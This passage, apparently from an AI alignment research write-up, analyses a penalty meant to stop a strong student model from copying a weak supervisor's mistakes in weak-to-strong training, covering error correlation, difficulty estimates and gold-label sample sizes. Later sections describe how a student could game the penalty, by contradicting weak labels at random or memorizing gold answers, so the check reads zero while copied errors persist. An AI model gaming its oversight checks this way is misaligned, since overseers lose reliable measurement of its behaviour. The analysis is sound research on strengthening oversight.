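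The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that could have been chosen, so, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, two particular programs could fail on entirely different inputs without contradicting the theorem. θ(x) measures only how often programmers fail on an input, so it includes common misconceptions as well as ordinary difficulty.

A supervisor and its student come from different training processes and have different error rates. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to programs developed by different methods, giving each method its own difficulty function. The excess is then the covariance of the two functions. In the easy-and-hard example, the supervisor's error rates are 15 percentage points above and below their average, and the student's are 11 points above and below theirs. The covariance is therefore 0.15 × 0.11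 = 0.0165, which is the difference between the 4.05% of inputs that both get wrong and the 2.4% expected under independence. If the two models had high error rates on different inputs, the covariance could be zero or negative.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defense system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

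Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of these failures came from the same mistake in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most trouble.

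A penalty for dependence would have penalized these programs as if they were copies of one another. But the experiment concerned a single small program, so its tenfold excess doesn't show how large the effect is in language models.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

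This measure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it does not show whether they tend to err on the same questions. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by calculating how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincide on each question and counting only agreement above that rate.

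Other work measures the correlation between errors directly, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two models err on exactly the same inputs. The correlation with the supervisor is 0.13 for the honest student and 0.55 for the correlated student. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

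*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers when they judged pairs of chatbot replies. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters are public, the correlation was only 0.07. These mixed pairs are closer to the weak-to-strong case, so shared difficulty may matter less when one model is much more capable. But the study could not identify the cause of the lower correlation. Two models with very different error rates also cannot have a high correlation, even if the better one errs only where the worse one does.

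Goel and colleagues call their refined similarity index CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It starts from the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities, then corrects for chance using only the average probability each model gives to correct answers. Because this correction doesn't account for difficulty, the index can be positive for an honest student. The simpler version described earlier, which uses only the answers, gives 0.12 in the easy-and-hard example.

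Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between student and supervisor before weak-to-strong training, so copying during that training cannot explain it. This initial similarity correlated with the student's later accuracy gain at −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. Pairs of models therefore differ in how much their errors coincide even before the student trains on weak labels.

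They also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, rising slightly on the hardest, and they concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the trend. This finding does not show how much difficulty contributes to the similarity of any particular pair of models.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, addressed that question with item response theory, a method used to analyze exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of answers:

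P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢ × abilityⱼ + dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates able models from less able ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted these expected results from the actual ones and measured the remaining correlation. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the similarity found by Goel and colleagues' method and by Kim and colleagues' method, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

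Human supervisors and models also find some of the same inputs hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with three trained coders on texts from 14 political science papers. Disagreement between the models and the coders was concentrated in texts on which the coders also disagreed with each other.

### What the penalty does to an honest student

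If the student's errors stay independent of the supervisor's within each half of the example, the gap that the penalty measures is about

0.47 × (student's error rate on hard inputs − its error rate on easy inputs)

It is zero only if the student is equally accurate on both halves. The student may be unable to reduce its error rate on hard inputs from 23% to 1%. It could raise its error rate on easy inputs from 1% to 23%, but that would have no benefit and would lower overall accuracy from 88% to 77%, below the supervisor's 80%.

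A student that can predict the weak label could also pass the test by sometimes contradicting it. Suppose the student reverses its answer on a random fifth of the hard inputs where it agrees with the supervisor. This corrects about 160 shared mistakes and creates about 1,000 new ones. The student now errs on 16% of the inputs the supervisor got right and 16% of those the supervisor got wrong, so it passes, but its accuracy has fallen to 84%. On hard inputs alone, the two error rates are 38% and 18%.

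The penalty encourages this behavior by pushing the student's answers away from the weak label. The weak-label loss cannot correct this, because the honest student fails the test.

### Giving the adversary a difficulty estimate

One fix is to give the adversary an estimate of each input's difficulty, D, as well as S and Y. The target becomes I(S;W|Y,D) = 0, so among inputs with the same true answer and difficulty, the student must err equally often whether the supervisor was right or wrong. In the example, the honest student passes if D correctly separates easy inputs from hard ones.

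This assumes that D captures everything that makes an input hard for both models. If D is a noisy estimate, some of the dependence remains. Suppose D records whether another model answered correctly, and that this model has the same error rates as the student and makes independent errors within each half. Among the inputs the other model got right, the honest student still errs on about 20% of those the supervisor got wrong and 9% of those the supervisor got right. Almost the whole gap remains because 44% of the inputs the other model got right are hard.

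Averaging over many models would help, but difficulty is hard to measure well. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used language models to simulate students taking tests, and the simulated success rates correlated with those of real students at 0.40 to 0.78. Ratings based on people may also be the wrong measure. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of automated short-answer scoring, found that the answers human graders struggled to score consistently were not reliably harder for language models.

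The opposite danger is a difficulty estimate that contains the supervisor's own mistakes. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that one model's errors reflect both the difficulty of a question and that model's particular weaknesses. In the extreme case, D records only whether the supervisor answered correctly. On a yes-or-no task, D and Y together then determine W, so S can add no information about W, and even an exact copy of the supervisor passes.

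Estimating difficulty from a group of similar models causes a milder form of the same problem. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors appeared unrelated, because any mistake common to the forests made an input count as hard. The correlation between the forests' errors appeared as they added other kinds of model to the estimate. If researchers estimated difficulty from models that resemble the weak supervisor, the inputs it characteristically gets wrong would count as hard, and a student could copy its mistakes on them without penalty.

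Including the student in the group used to estimate difficulty also distorts the result. Fitting a separate difficulty to each question makes the models' deviations from expectation roughly cancel on that question. With 24 models, this alone pushes the average correlation between models toward −1/23, or about −0.04. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports exactly this average for 24 models, so this is weak evidence that their errors are independent. The difficulty estimate for the penalty should come from a varied group that excludes both the student and its supervisor.

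Adding more detail to D does not solve the problem either. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of correct and incorrect answers, conditioning on some hidden variable makes the models independent. For a supervisor and a student, four values of this variable are enough, one for each combination of right and wrong. The pattern of errors alone therefore cannot show whether the same inputs are hard for both models or one model has copied the other.

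*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of estimating difficulty separately for each question, which is the most detailed estimate possible. Small language models repeatedly answered questions that called for rough numerical estimates. Once the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. The models tended to miss in the same direction, which suggests shared misconceptions, and subtracting each question's average removed these along with the question's difficulty.

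### Comparing the student with a reference student

The other fix uses a reference student, a copy of the same pretrained model that has never trained on these weak labels. Its mistakes may still match the supervisor's, but it cannot have copied them from the labels. The penalty then applies only to the amount by which the student's dependence on the supervisor exceeds the reference student's.

The correlated student's error rate is 45 percentage points higher on inputs its supervisor gets wrong than on inputs its supervisor gets right. A reference student with the honest student's error rates has a gap of about 10 points, so the penalty would apply to the other 35 points.

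This works only if the reference student finds the same inputs hard and is about as accurate as an honest student would be. Without the weak labels, the reference student may be less accurate. If it erred on 10% of easy inputs and 40% of hard ones, its gap would be 14 points, and a student could add 4 points of copying without penalty. If it were more accurate than the student, with error rates of 0.5% on easy inputs and 10% on hard ones, its gap would be under 5 points and an honest student would be penalized.

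The comparison also leaves mistakes that the student learned in pretraining unpenalized, because the reference student could make them too. If pretraining has taught a model to predict what people think, as Burns and colleagues expect of future models, a reference student could reproduce a human supervisor's errors without seeing any of the supervisor's labels.

Goel and colleagues published the data closest to such a comparison. They used the same strong model, trained on true labels, as the reference, and split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the reference were each right. The table shows the weak-to-strong student's approximate accuracy in each group, averaged over 12 model pairs and 15 tasks.

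| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 97% | 72% |
| Reference wrong | 42% | 12% |

Even on questions that the reference got right, the student erred 3% of the time where the supervisor was right and 28% where it was wrong. Shared difficulty could explain some of this 25-point gap, since a correct answer from the reference doesn't guarantee that a question is easy. The honest student in the example has an 11-point gap on the same comparison. The real student's gap is more than twice as large, which suggests copying, but the example's numbers are invented, so they can't show how much copying occurred.

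The bottom row shows dependence worth keeping. Where the reference was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time if the supervisor was right, but only 12% if the supervisor was wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to useful knowledge the student acquired from its supervisor. Closing this gap could remove the correct answers that come from that knowledge.

Their reference also needed about 5,000 true labels. Anyone with that many could use the reference itself instead of training a student on weak labels. A practical reference would have to learn from far fewer true labels, or answer from a prompt without further training.

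Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, which causes of agreement a baseline may account for, and then comparing several reasonable baselines. When the results differ, they look for a pattern in the agreement left unexplained. On the larger leaderboard, they fitted a baseline with two kinds of ability and found that models clustered by developer and model family rather than by the subjects they were good at. They interpreted this as shared behavior that question difficulty could not explain.

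## How many gold labels the penalty needs

The examples so far have used exact error rates, but a real project has to estimate them from its gold subset. The number of labels it needs depends on the goal. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, about 100 labels can be enough to detect heavy imitation. Measuring the amount of imitation to within a few percentage points takes thousands. Removing it through training takes at least as many, because the penalty responds to chance fluctuations in the gold subset as well as to real dependence.

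### Supervisor errors as the bottleneck

Suppose a gold subset contains 250 true yeses and 250 true noes. If the supervisor is 80% accurate in both classes, it labels 200 inputs correctly and 50 incorrectly in each class. If it is 95% accurate, it mislabels only about 12 per class. Copying is therefore harder to measure when the supervisor is more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes for the student to copy.

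Within each class, the condition compares the student's accuracy on the n_r inputs the supervisor got right with its accuracy on the n_w inputs the supervisor got wrong. If the student's true accuracy is p in both cells, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance fluctuations) is

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n_r + 1/n_w)]

For a student that is 88% accurate in every cell, this comes to √[0.1056 × (1/200 + 1/50)] = 0.051, or about 5 percentage points. With the 95% accurate supervisor, it is about 9 points. Increasing the number of inputs that the supervisor got right from 200 to 20,000 would only reduce the first figure to 4.6 points.

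To get the standard error down to 2 points with the 80% accurate supervisor, the total number of labels N has to satisfy

0.1056 × (1/0.4N + 1/0.1N) = 1.32/N = 0.02²

which gives N = 3,300. With the 95% accurate supervisor, N is about 11,000.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group of only a few people may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity. Very small cells have the same problem. If an error cell holds a single input and the student gets it wrong, that proves little, since an independent student would also get it wrong 12% of the time. With 100 labels and a 95% accurate supervisor, a given error cell has an 8% chance of being empty, which leaves nothing to compare in that class.

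### Detecting imitation and measuring it

Detection takes fewer labels when the gap is large. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number required. For one true class, in the notation used here, it is

N = 7.85 × [p_r(1 − p_r)/c_r + p_w(1 − p_w)/c_w] / (gap − t)²

Here p_r and p_w are the student's accuracies in the two cells, c_r and c_w are the cells' shares of the whole gold subset, and t is the largest gap the researcher will tolerate. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows the results for t = 0 and the numbers needed for a standard error of 2 points.

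| Goal | Supervisor 80% accurate | Supervisor 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap between 97% and 52% | 100 | 390 |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 80% | 1,400 | 5,200 |
| Measure a gap with a standard error of 2 points | 3,300 | 11,000 |

The first row describes the correlated student. With 100 labels and the weaker supervisor, each class has 40 inputs that the supervisor got right and 10 it got wrong. The student would typically get 39 of the 40 and 5 of the 10 right. The formula is only approximate for cells this small. Averaging the gaps in the two classes would roughly halve the numbers in the table, but gaps in opposite directions would cancel.

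Detecting imitation takes more gold labels than detecting dependence, because an honest student can have a gap of about 10 points just from finding the same examples hard as its supervisor does. Setting t to 10 points to allow for this raises the requirement in the first cell of the table from 100 to about 165. The true number would be higher, since researchers would also have to estimate that gap, for example with a reference student.

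Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, studied a similar scarcity, in which everyone's group is known but few true outcomes are. They repeatedly drew 50, 100 or 200 labeled examples from four fairness datasets and estimated the gap in true positive rates between two groups. Many estimates were two or three times too large, and a fair number had the wrong sign. They also simulated a 5-point gap in a population where the smaller group's positive cases made up 4% of the data. Estimating that gap to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, took at least 96,000 labels. Their method reduces the error by also using unlabeled data.

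Actual audits often fall far short of these numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. Its median group had 308 patients and its smallest had 30.

### Training the dependence away

If training removes the whole gap on a fixed set of 500 gold inputs, the gap on other inputs would still typically be about 5 points, because the gap on the gold set included a chance fluctuation of that size. This assumes the student has not otherwise overfitted those 500 inputs.

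Small batches also add noise. In a batch of 64 gold inputs, each error cell has about six inputs, and the standard error of the gap is 14 points. A penalty on the squared gap would therefore be as large, on average, for an independent student as if it had a real gap of 14 points. One solution is to multiply the gaps from two separate batches instead of squaring one gap, because their chance errors cancel on average.

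Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, worked out how many labels equalized odds requires in theory. They start with a simple test of a finished predictor, which reports a violation if the larger of the two observed gaps exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test passes a predictor with no gap and catches one with a gap of at least α, provided that

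N > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² × P_min)

where P_min is the share of inputs in the smallest of the four cells. For the correlated student, with α = 0.45, P_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,100 labels, roughly 50 times the estimate in the table. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, and its constants are loose.

The formula is more useful for showing how the number of labels needed changes. Halving the gap quadruples it, and halving the smallest cell doubles it. Woodworth and colleagues explain that the dependence on the smallest cell is unavoidable because a rare combination still needs enough examples.

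Training a student to be independent can require more gold labels than testing whether it is. When there are many models to choose from, some will look independent on the sample by chance. If training picks the most accurate model among those with a small gap on the sample, the upper bound on that model's true gap grows with the complexity of the set of models it can choose from. In at least one constructed case, the true gap grows this way too. A large student can represent a very large number of functions, so 500 labels that are adequate for testing it may be too few for training it. It may also memorize the gold inputs. Bounds of this kind are generally too loose to use for working out how many labels a neural network would need.

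They solve this by keeping half of the labels for a correction after training. The correction changes some of the predictor's answers at random, with probabilities that depend only on the answer and the person's group. It has four numbers to learn, so the number of labels needed to control the final gap no longer depends on the size of the model. In weak-to-strong training, the correction would need the supervisor's label for every new input, so the supervisor would have to remain in use.

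A correction can greatly reduce accuracy if the student imitates heavily. For the correlated student, the best possible correction would lower accuracy from 88% to 67%. Woodworth and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the protected attribute matches the outcome, say, 95% of the time and another feature matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate predictor copies the attribute. Correcting that predictor leaves only a constant answer, which is right half the time, although a predictor using the other feature would be 90% accurate and satisfy equalized odds. They conclude that training itself has to enforce the condition. The correction can then remove a small remaining gap.

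Choosing among a few trained models takes fewer labels than training one. Li and Cai's label requirement depends on the uncertain directions, and there are at most m − 1 of these when choosing among m supervisors for a linear student. By similar reasoning, a modest set of held-out gold-labeled inputs could help researchers choose among five students trained with different penalty weights.

### An experiment with 500 labeled examples

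The most encouraging evidence about small adversary datasets comes from Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. They used the same Adult income task as Zhang and colleagues, again with sex as the protected attribute. The predictor had one hidden layer of 128 units. An adversary, attached through a gradient reversal layer, was trained to predict sex from that hidden layer. They trained the predictor on the full training data but the adversary on only 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples. They ran each setting ten times and averaged the results on 8,140 test cases.

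Without an adversary, the predictor was 82.3% accurate. Its accuracy differed between women and men by 10.8 percentage points among people earning $50,000 or less, and by 5.9 points among those earning more.

In most cases, an adversary trained on only 500 examples, about 1.5% of the training data, significantly affected the fairness measures. Some of the adversary's training sets reflected the full data, which was 67% men, while others had equal numbers of women and men. The balanced sets made the adversary much more effective and the results more consistent between runs, but they also reduced accuracy more.

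Beutel and colleagues also varied the incomes in the adversary's data. Their adversary did not receive the true income, so a set with both income groups pushed the predictor toward demographic parity, while a set with only one group enforced conditional parity within that group. As expected, the gap within each income group shrank most when the adversary's data came only from that group.

These results carry over only partly to weak supervision, because the scarce information was the protected attribute. The predictor still had the true incomes of all of the roughly 33,000 people in the training data, so its main objective trained it to predict the truth rather than weak labels.

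Balancing the data is also harder for supervisor errors than for gender. Beutel and colleagues could assemble 250 women and 250 men, but nobody can pick out 250 inputs that the supervisor got wrong and 250 that it got right without gold labels. Finding 250 mistakes would take about 1,250 gold labels with an 80% accurate supervisor and 5,000 with a 95% accurate one. Giving the mistakes extra weight would balance their influence, but it wouldn't make the estimates less noisy.

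With only 500 examples, batches of 32 and 100,000 training steps, each example passed through the adversary about 6,400 times, compared with about 100 times for each example in the main training. This repetition apparently did not harm a network with 128 hidden units, but it might harm a large language model.

### More possible answers and larger adversaries

The number of gold labels needed rises quickly when there are more than two possible answers. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017) determines how many samples the best possible test needs to tell conditional independence from a fixed amount of dependence. If S, W and Y each have k possible values, the number of samples grows as k^(7/4), so going from 2 answers to 20 would multiply it by about 56. If only Y gains values and S and W still have two each, the number grows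 as k^(6/7), and the same change would multiply it by about 7.

Their test uses only values of Y that occur at least four times in the sample. For a task with scores from 0 to 100, researchers with a small gold subset would therefore have to group similar scores. In a multiple-choice task, they could reduce S and W to right or wrong, but the comparison would then not show whether the student chose the same wrong option as its supervisor.

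Small samples also make dependence look stronger than it is. *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity* (2019) found that the direct estimate of conditional mutual information was too high in simulations where the true value was zero, especially for variables with many values. For k answer options and N labels, a standard approximation puts the average excess at k(k − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits. With 500 labels, this is 0.003 bits for yes-or-no answers and 0.05 bits for four options, compared with the correlated student's true leak of 0.17 bits.

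This problem is worse for an adversary that takes activations as input. A linear adversary with 4,000 activations as inputs can almost always fit 500 weak labels perfectly, even if the activations are unrelated to the labels. Its loss on those examples would be close to zero even for an independent student, and the penalty would push the student to remove patterns that exist only by chance. An adversary that takes a single probability as input and has two parameters per class can overfit far less.

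### Which inputs to label

Choosing the gold inputs at random is safe but yields few supervisor errors. Researchers may prefer to choose inputs by their weak label, or those on which the student and supervisor disagree. These two alternatives affect the independence condition differently.

If the probability q of choosing an input depends only on its weak label, then

P(S | W, Y, chosen) = P(S | W, Y) × q(W) / q(W) = P(S | W, Y)

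so the student's expected accuracy in each cell stays the same. If the probability is instead c where S and W agree and d where they disagree, then within each true class

odds ratio among chosen inputs = odds ratio among all inputs × (c/d)²

The odds ratio is the student's odds of predicting yes when the supervisor predicted yes, divided by its odds of predicting yes when the supervisor predicted no. It is 1 for an independent student. Labeling disagreements more often moves the ratio away from 1 in the labeled sample, which creates dependence even if the student is independent on the full data.

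The table shows what happens if researchers label every disagreement and a quarter of the agreements.

| Student's accuracy | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent student, all inputs | 88% | 88% |
| Independent student, chosen inputs | 65% | 97% |
| Correlated student, all inputs | 97% | 52% |
| Correlated student, chosen inputs | 89% | 81% |

The independent student now appears to contradict its supervisor, so a penalty would push it toward the weak labels. The correlated student's gap has shrunk from 45 points to 8. If researchers labeled only disagreements, the gold subset would contain no copied mistakes, and the student would be right exactly when the supervisor was wrong, whatever it had learned.

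Epidemiologists call this effect selection bias. Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, show that an odds ratio remains unbiased if selection depends on only one of the two variables, but not if it depends on both. Medical researchers have also tried labeling only disagreements, in a method called discrepancy analysis. They compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect one and use a third test to settle the cases where the two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), says that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

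Reweighting removes the bias if researchers know the selection probabilities. In the example, they would count each chosen agreement four times, which restores the original rates on average. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes an equivalent correction, which divides the observed odds ratio by one calculated from the selection probabilities. Reweighting cannot work if some combinations had no chance of selection. Each input should keep its original weight even if the student's answer changes during training.

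Sampling by weak label is most useful when the supervisor favors one answer. If a supervisor is right on 95% of true yeses and 65% of true noes, and the classes are the same size, a random sample of 500 would include only about 12 true yeses that it labeled no. Choosing 400 inputs with a weak no and 100 with a weak yes would raise that number to about 29 and still include 27 true noes that it labeled yes. For an 88% accurate student, the larger of the two standard errors would fall from 9.4 points to 7.2. When the supervisor is equally accurate on two classes of the same size, as in the running example, random sampling already gives equal numbers of each weak label, and changing the proportions would help one class but hurt the other.

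Researchers could also choose which inputs to label by predicting where the supervisor is wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to judge from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. In tests on general knowledge, mathematics and chess, the network scored a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one 83% to 92% of the time. The paper used these scores to discard doubtful weak labels, not to choose inputs for labeling. The network needs true labels for training, although these can come from another dataset with the same format.

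Using the scores to choose which inputs to label may bring only a modest gain. Suppose they flag two-thirds of a 95% accurate supervisor's mistakes and 15% of its correct answers, which is about what one would expect from a network of this quality. Labeling 250 flagged and 250 unflagged inputs would then uncover about 52 mistakes, compared with 25 from 500 random inputs. But flagged inputs are probably harder for the student too, so the sample needs reweighting. The five or so mistakes from the unflagged group would then represent a third of all the supervisor's mistakes, making the 52 about as informative as 32 random ones.

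### Errors in the gold labels

Errors in the gold labels distort the supervisor-error cells most, because those cells are small. Suppose the experts who provide the gold labels mislabel a random 5% of the inputs, and the supervisor is 80% accurate. The table shows the inputs with a gold label of yes.

| Weak label | True answer is no | Apparent accuracy, perfect student | Apparent accuracy, independent student |
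|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1% | 99% | 87% |
| No | 17% | 83% | 75% |

In 17% of the cases where the supervisor seems to be wrong, the experts are wrong instead. The perfect student therefore has an apparent gap of 16 points, and the independent student has an apparent gap of 12. If the supervisor were 95% accurate, like the experts, the experts would be the ones who were wrong in half of its apparent mistakes, and the perfect student's gap would be about 50 points.

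A penalty would push the student to close these false gaps, perhaps by becoming less accurate where the supervisor is right. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes a similar effect in fairness. When only one group's labels are noisy, forcing equal rates can reduce accuracy for the group with clean labels.

Collecting more gold labels of the same quality doesn't help. The independent student's false gap is about two standard errors with 500 labels and six with 5,000. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. In simulations of 120 days each, they controlled for people's ratings of the heat instead of the actual temperature, and ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths 92% of the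 time. They also show that larger samples make such false findings more likely.

Rechecking the gold labels that differ from the weak labels would remove most of this error. In the 500-label example, that is about 115 labels. Researchers should not choose which labels to recheck by whether they differ from the student's answers, because on a yes-or-no task every correction would then favor the student.

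Rechecking in this way cannot find mistakes that the experts share with the supervisor, and these shared mistakes have the opposite effect on the measured gap. In the worst case, the experts accept exactly the 96 mistakes that the correlated student copied. The student would then seem to be right on 97% of the inputs the supervisor got right and 100% of those it got wrong, so almost all signs of copying would disappear. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) finds the same two effects when doctors evaluate a test against an imperfect standard. Errors in the standard bias the result one way, but if the test and the standard tend to err together, that can bias it the other way.

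Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, recommend checking how much label error it would take to overturn a conclusion. They applied this to criminal risk scores, where the data record new arrests instead of new crimes, and found that even small label biases could cast doubt on conclusions about fairness. A similar check is easy for the penalty. With an 80% accurate supervisor and random gold errors, a perfect student would show a gap of about 4 points if the experts were wrong 1% of the time, 7 points at 2% and 16 points at 5%. A gap is not evidence of imitation if it is no larger than the gap a perfect student would show at the experts' likely error rate.

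## Whether the penalty carries over to inputs without gold labels

The penalty applies to inputs with gold labels, but people want the student's answers on the inputs without them. If the two sets of inputs are similar, the main danger is that the student memorizes the gold answers. They usually differ when people can establish true answers only for the easier questions, and then the student can fail without memorizing anything.

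### Memorizing the gold answers

Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs with weak labels, 500 of which also have gold labels, and the supervisor is 80% accurate. A student could give the true answer on the 100 gold inputs that the supervisor got wrong and copy the supervisor everywhere else. Its output S would then equal the true answer Y on every gold input. Within each true class, S would be constant and carry no information about the weak label W, so the penalty would be zero however strong the adversary is.

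This student has to memorize only 100 exceptions, about 1% of the training inputs, which is easy for a large model. It then agrees with 9,900 of the 10,000 weak labels, while a perfect student agrees with only 8,000. The weak-label loss is therefore lower for the memorizing student, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. On new inputs, the memorizing student may repeat every one of its supervisor's mistakes.

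The student never receives the gold labels directly, but the adversary does, and the adversary's gradient passes information about them to the student. In the running example, the correlated student has 90% confidence in each answer, and λ = 0.8. The supervisor and the student both answer no on two gold inputs, A and B. The true answer is no for A and yes for B.

| | Input A (truth: no) | Input B (truth: yes) |
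|---|---|---|
| Adversary's probability for the actual weak label | 88% | 80% |
| Push toward no, from the weak-label loss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Push toward yes, from the penalty | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Net direction | Toward no | Toward yes |

The student gave the same output on both inputs and received the same weak label, yet each update moves it toward the true answer. With these settings, updates do this on about 90% of the gold inputs. The exceptions are inputs where the student has already corrected its supervisor's error, because the weak-label loss still outweighs the penalty there.

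A student flexible enough to treat each gold input separately will tend to memorize the gold answers and adjust its confidence to match the supervisor's reliability. This is because, among all outputs that are independent of W given Y on the gold subset, the ones with the lowest weak-label loss give yes a probability of 80% on every true yes and 20% on every true no.

Learning 500 true answers may also teach the student something about the task, in which case it will do better on new inputs too. But the penalty would be zero whether or not that happens.

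### Large networks that were fair only in training

Fairness researchers have seen this happen. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a large image network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using about 180,000 images. They added penalties for treating men and women differently and measured the gap between the sexes in AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows the gap averaged over the five conditions.

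| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact (similar to demographic parity) | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The network fitted its training data so well that the gap there was almost zero even without a penalty, so the penalties had little to correct. Cherepanova and colleagues emphasize that two of the three penalties made the test gap larger. However, the test set had only 234 images, so some of these differences could be due to chance. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the equalized-odds penalty made no difference. The equal-loss penalty reduced the test gap between the sexes, but for one of the conditions it widened the gaps between age groups.

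Their face-recognition experiments are closer to the weak-to-strong case, because there the training data did show a gap that the penalty could reduce. A smaller network learned to recognize 9,177 people and was then tested on 1,000 others. Without a penalty, it was more accurate for men than for women, by 3.0 percentage points in training and 4.6 in the test. A penalty on the difference in loss changed the training gap to −0.5 points, but the test gap fell only to 4.3.

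Another of their methods trained a larger network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. The gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on photographs of people who were not in it. Held-out data can therefore be misleading if it is too similar to the training data.

They also trained an adversary to identify a person's sex from the network's features. This time the effect did carry over to photographs of new people, where the adversary's accuracy fell from 97% to 44% because it ended up giving the same answer for every face. But the gap in recognition accuracy between men and women grew from 4.6 points to 8.4 when the penalty altered the features of women's faces. When it altered men's instead, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, mainly because accuracy for men dropped from 94% to 88%. This adversary did not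 receive the true answer, so the result is weak evidence about the conditional penalty, but it shows that defeating an adversary does not guarantee equal error rates.

### Separate data for the constraint

An obvious response is to enforce the condition on data the student does not otherwise train on. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this by calculating the penalty on a held-out set and using its gradient to update the whole network. In the X-ray experiments, the average test gap rose from 0.047 to between 0.054 and 0.091, depending on the penalty. They write that fairness on the test set got worse in every case, although their tables include a few improvements, such as a fall from 4.8 points to 4.3 in face recognition with the weakest penalty. They suggest that the network overfitted the held-out set as well, which had in effect become training data because its gradients updated every weight.

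Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, use the second dataset more sparingly. Like the method by Agarwal and colleagues, theirs assigns a penalty weight to each limit that the model might break. The model learns from the first dataset under the current penalty weights. The method uses the second dataset only to measure how far the model breaks each limit and to adjust the penalty weights. Because the second dataset determines only a few penalty weights, the model has little opportunity to memorize it. Cotter and colleagues prove, for two idealized versions of the method, that the difference between violations on the second dataset and violations on new data has a bound that does not depend on the model's size.

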